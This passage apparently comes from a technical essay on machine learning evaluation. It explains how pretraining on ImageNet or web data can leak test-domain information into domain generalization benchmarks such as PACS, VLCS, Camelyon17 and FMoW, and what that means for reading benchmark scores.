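A pretrained network may also have seen the test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, 2024) argues that supervised pretraining on ImageNet leaks information about the test data. The effect was clearest when the test domain resembled ImageNet and absent when the two were quite different. In PACS, for example, ImageNet's labelled photos are much closer to the photo domain than to the sketches. DomainBed's ERM reached 97.8% when photos were the held-out domain and 79.1% when sketches were. Some of that difference may be because photos are easier to classify, but the network had clearly seen more images like the photos during pretraining.

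Training from scratch would avoid the leak, but Yu points out that this is unrealistic because nearly everyone uses pretrained networks, and that datasets such as PACS and VLCS are too small for it.

The problem is worse for networks pretrained on large web collections, because often nobody outside the developer can check what those collections contain. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which can classify images from written descriptions without being trained on the benchmark. On the subsets where ordinary models showed negative correlations, the vision-language models showed positive ones, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. The researchers warn against interpreting this as robustness, because the ID and OOD images may both be unfamiliar to these models, or both may have been in their training data. In either case, the split no longer separates familiar images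 from unfamiliar ones.

If the pretraining data include the test examples with their labels, the model may have memorized the answers. If they include only unlabelled images from the test domain, the task becomes more like the one in WILDS 2.0. Pretraining can also remove a shift over time without including any test examples. FMoW tests models on satellite images from 2016 and 2017, but a network pretrained on images from the 2020s has already been trained on images of later buildings and images from newer sensors. Its score can still be a fair estimate of how well it classifies images from 2017, but it isn't evidence that a model trained only on past images can handle future ones.

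A hospital can benefit from a network pretrained on other hospitals' slides, and it has no reason to give up that advantage. But a benchmark score may overstate how well the network will do on slides that could not have been in its pretraining data. The hospital can avoid this problem by testing the network on unpublished slides that it collected after pretraining ended. These slides also come from the site where the model will be used.
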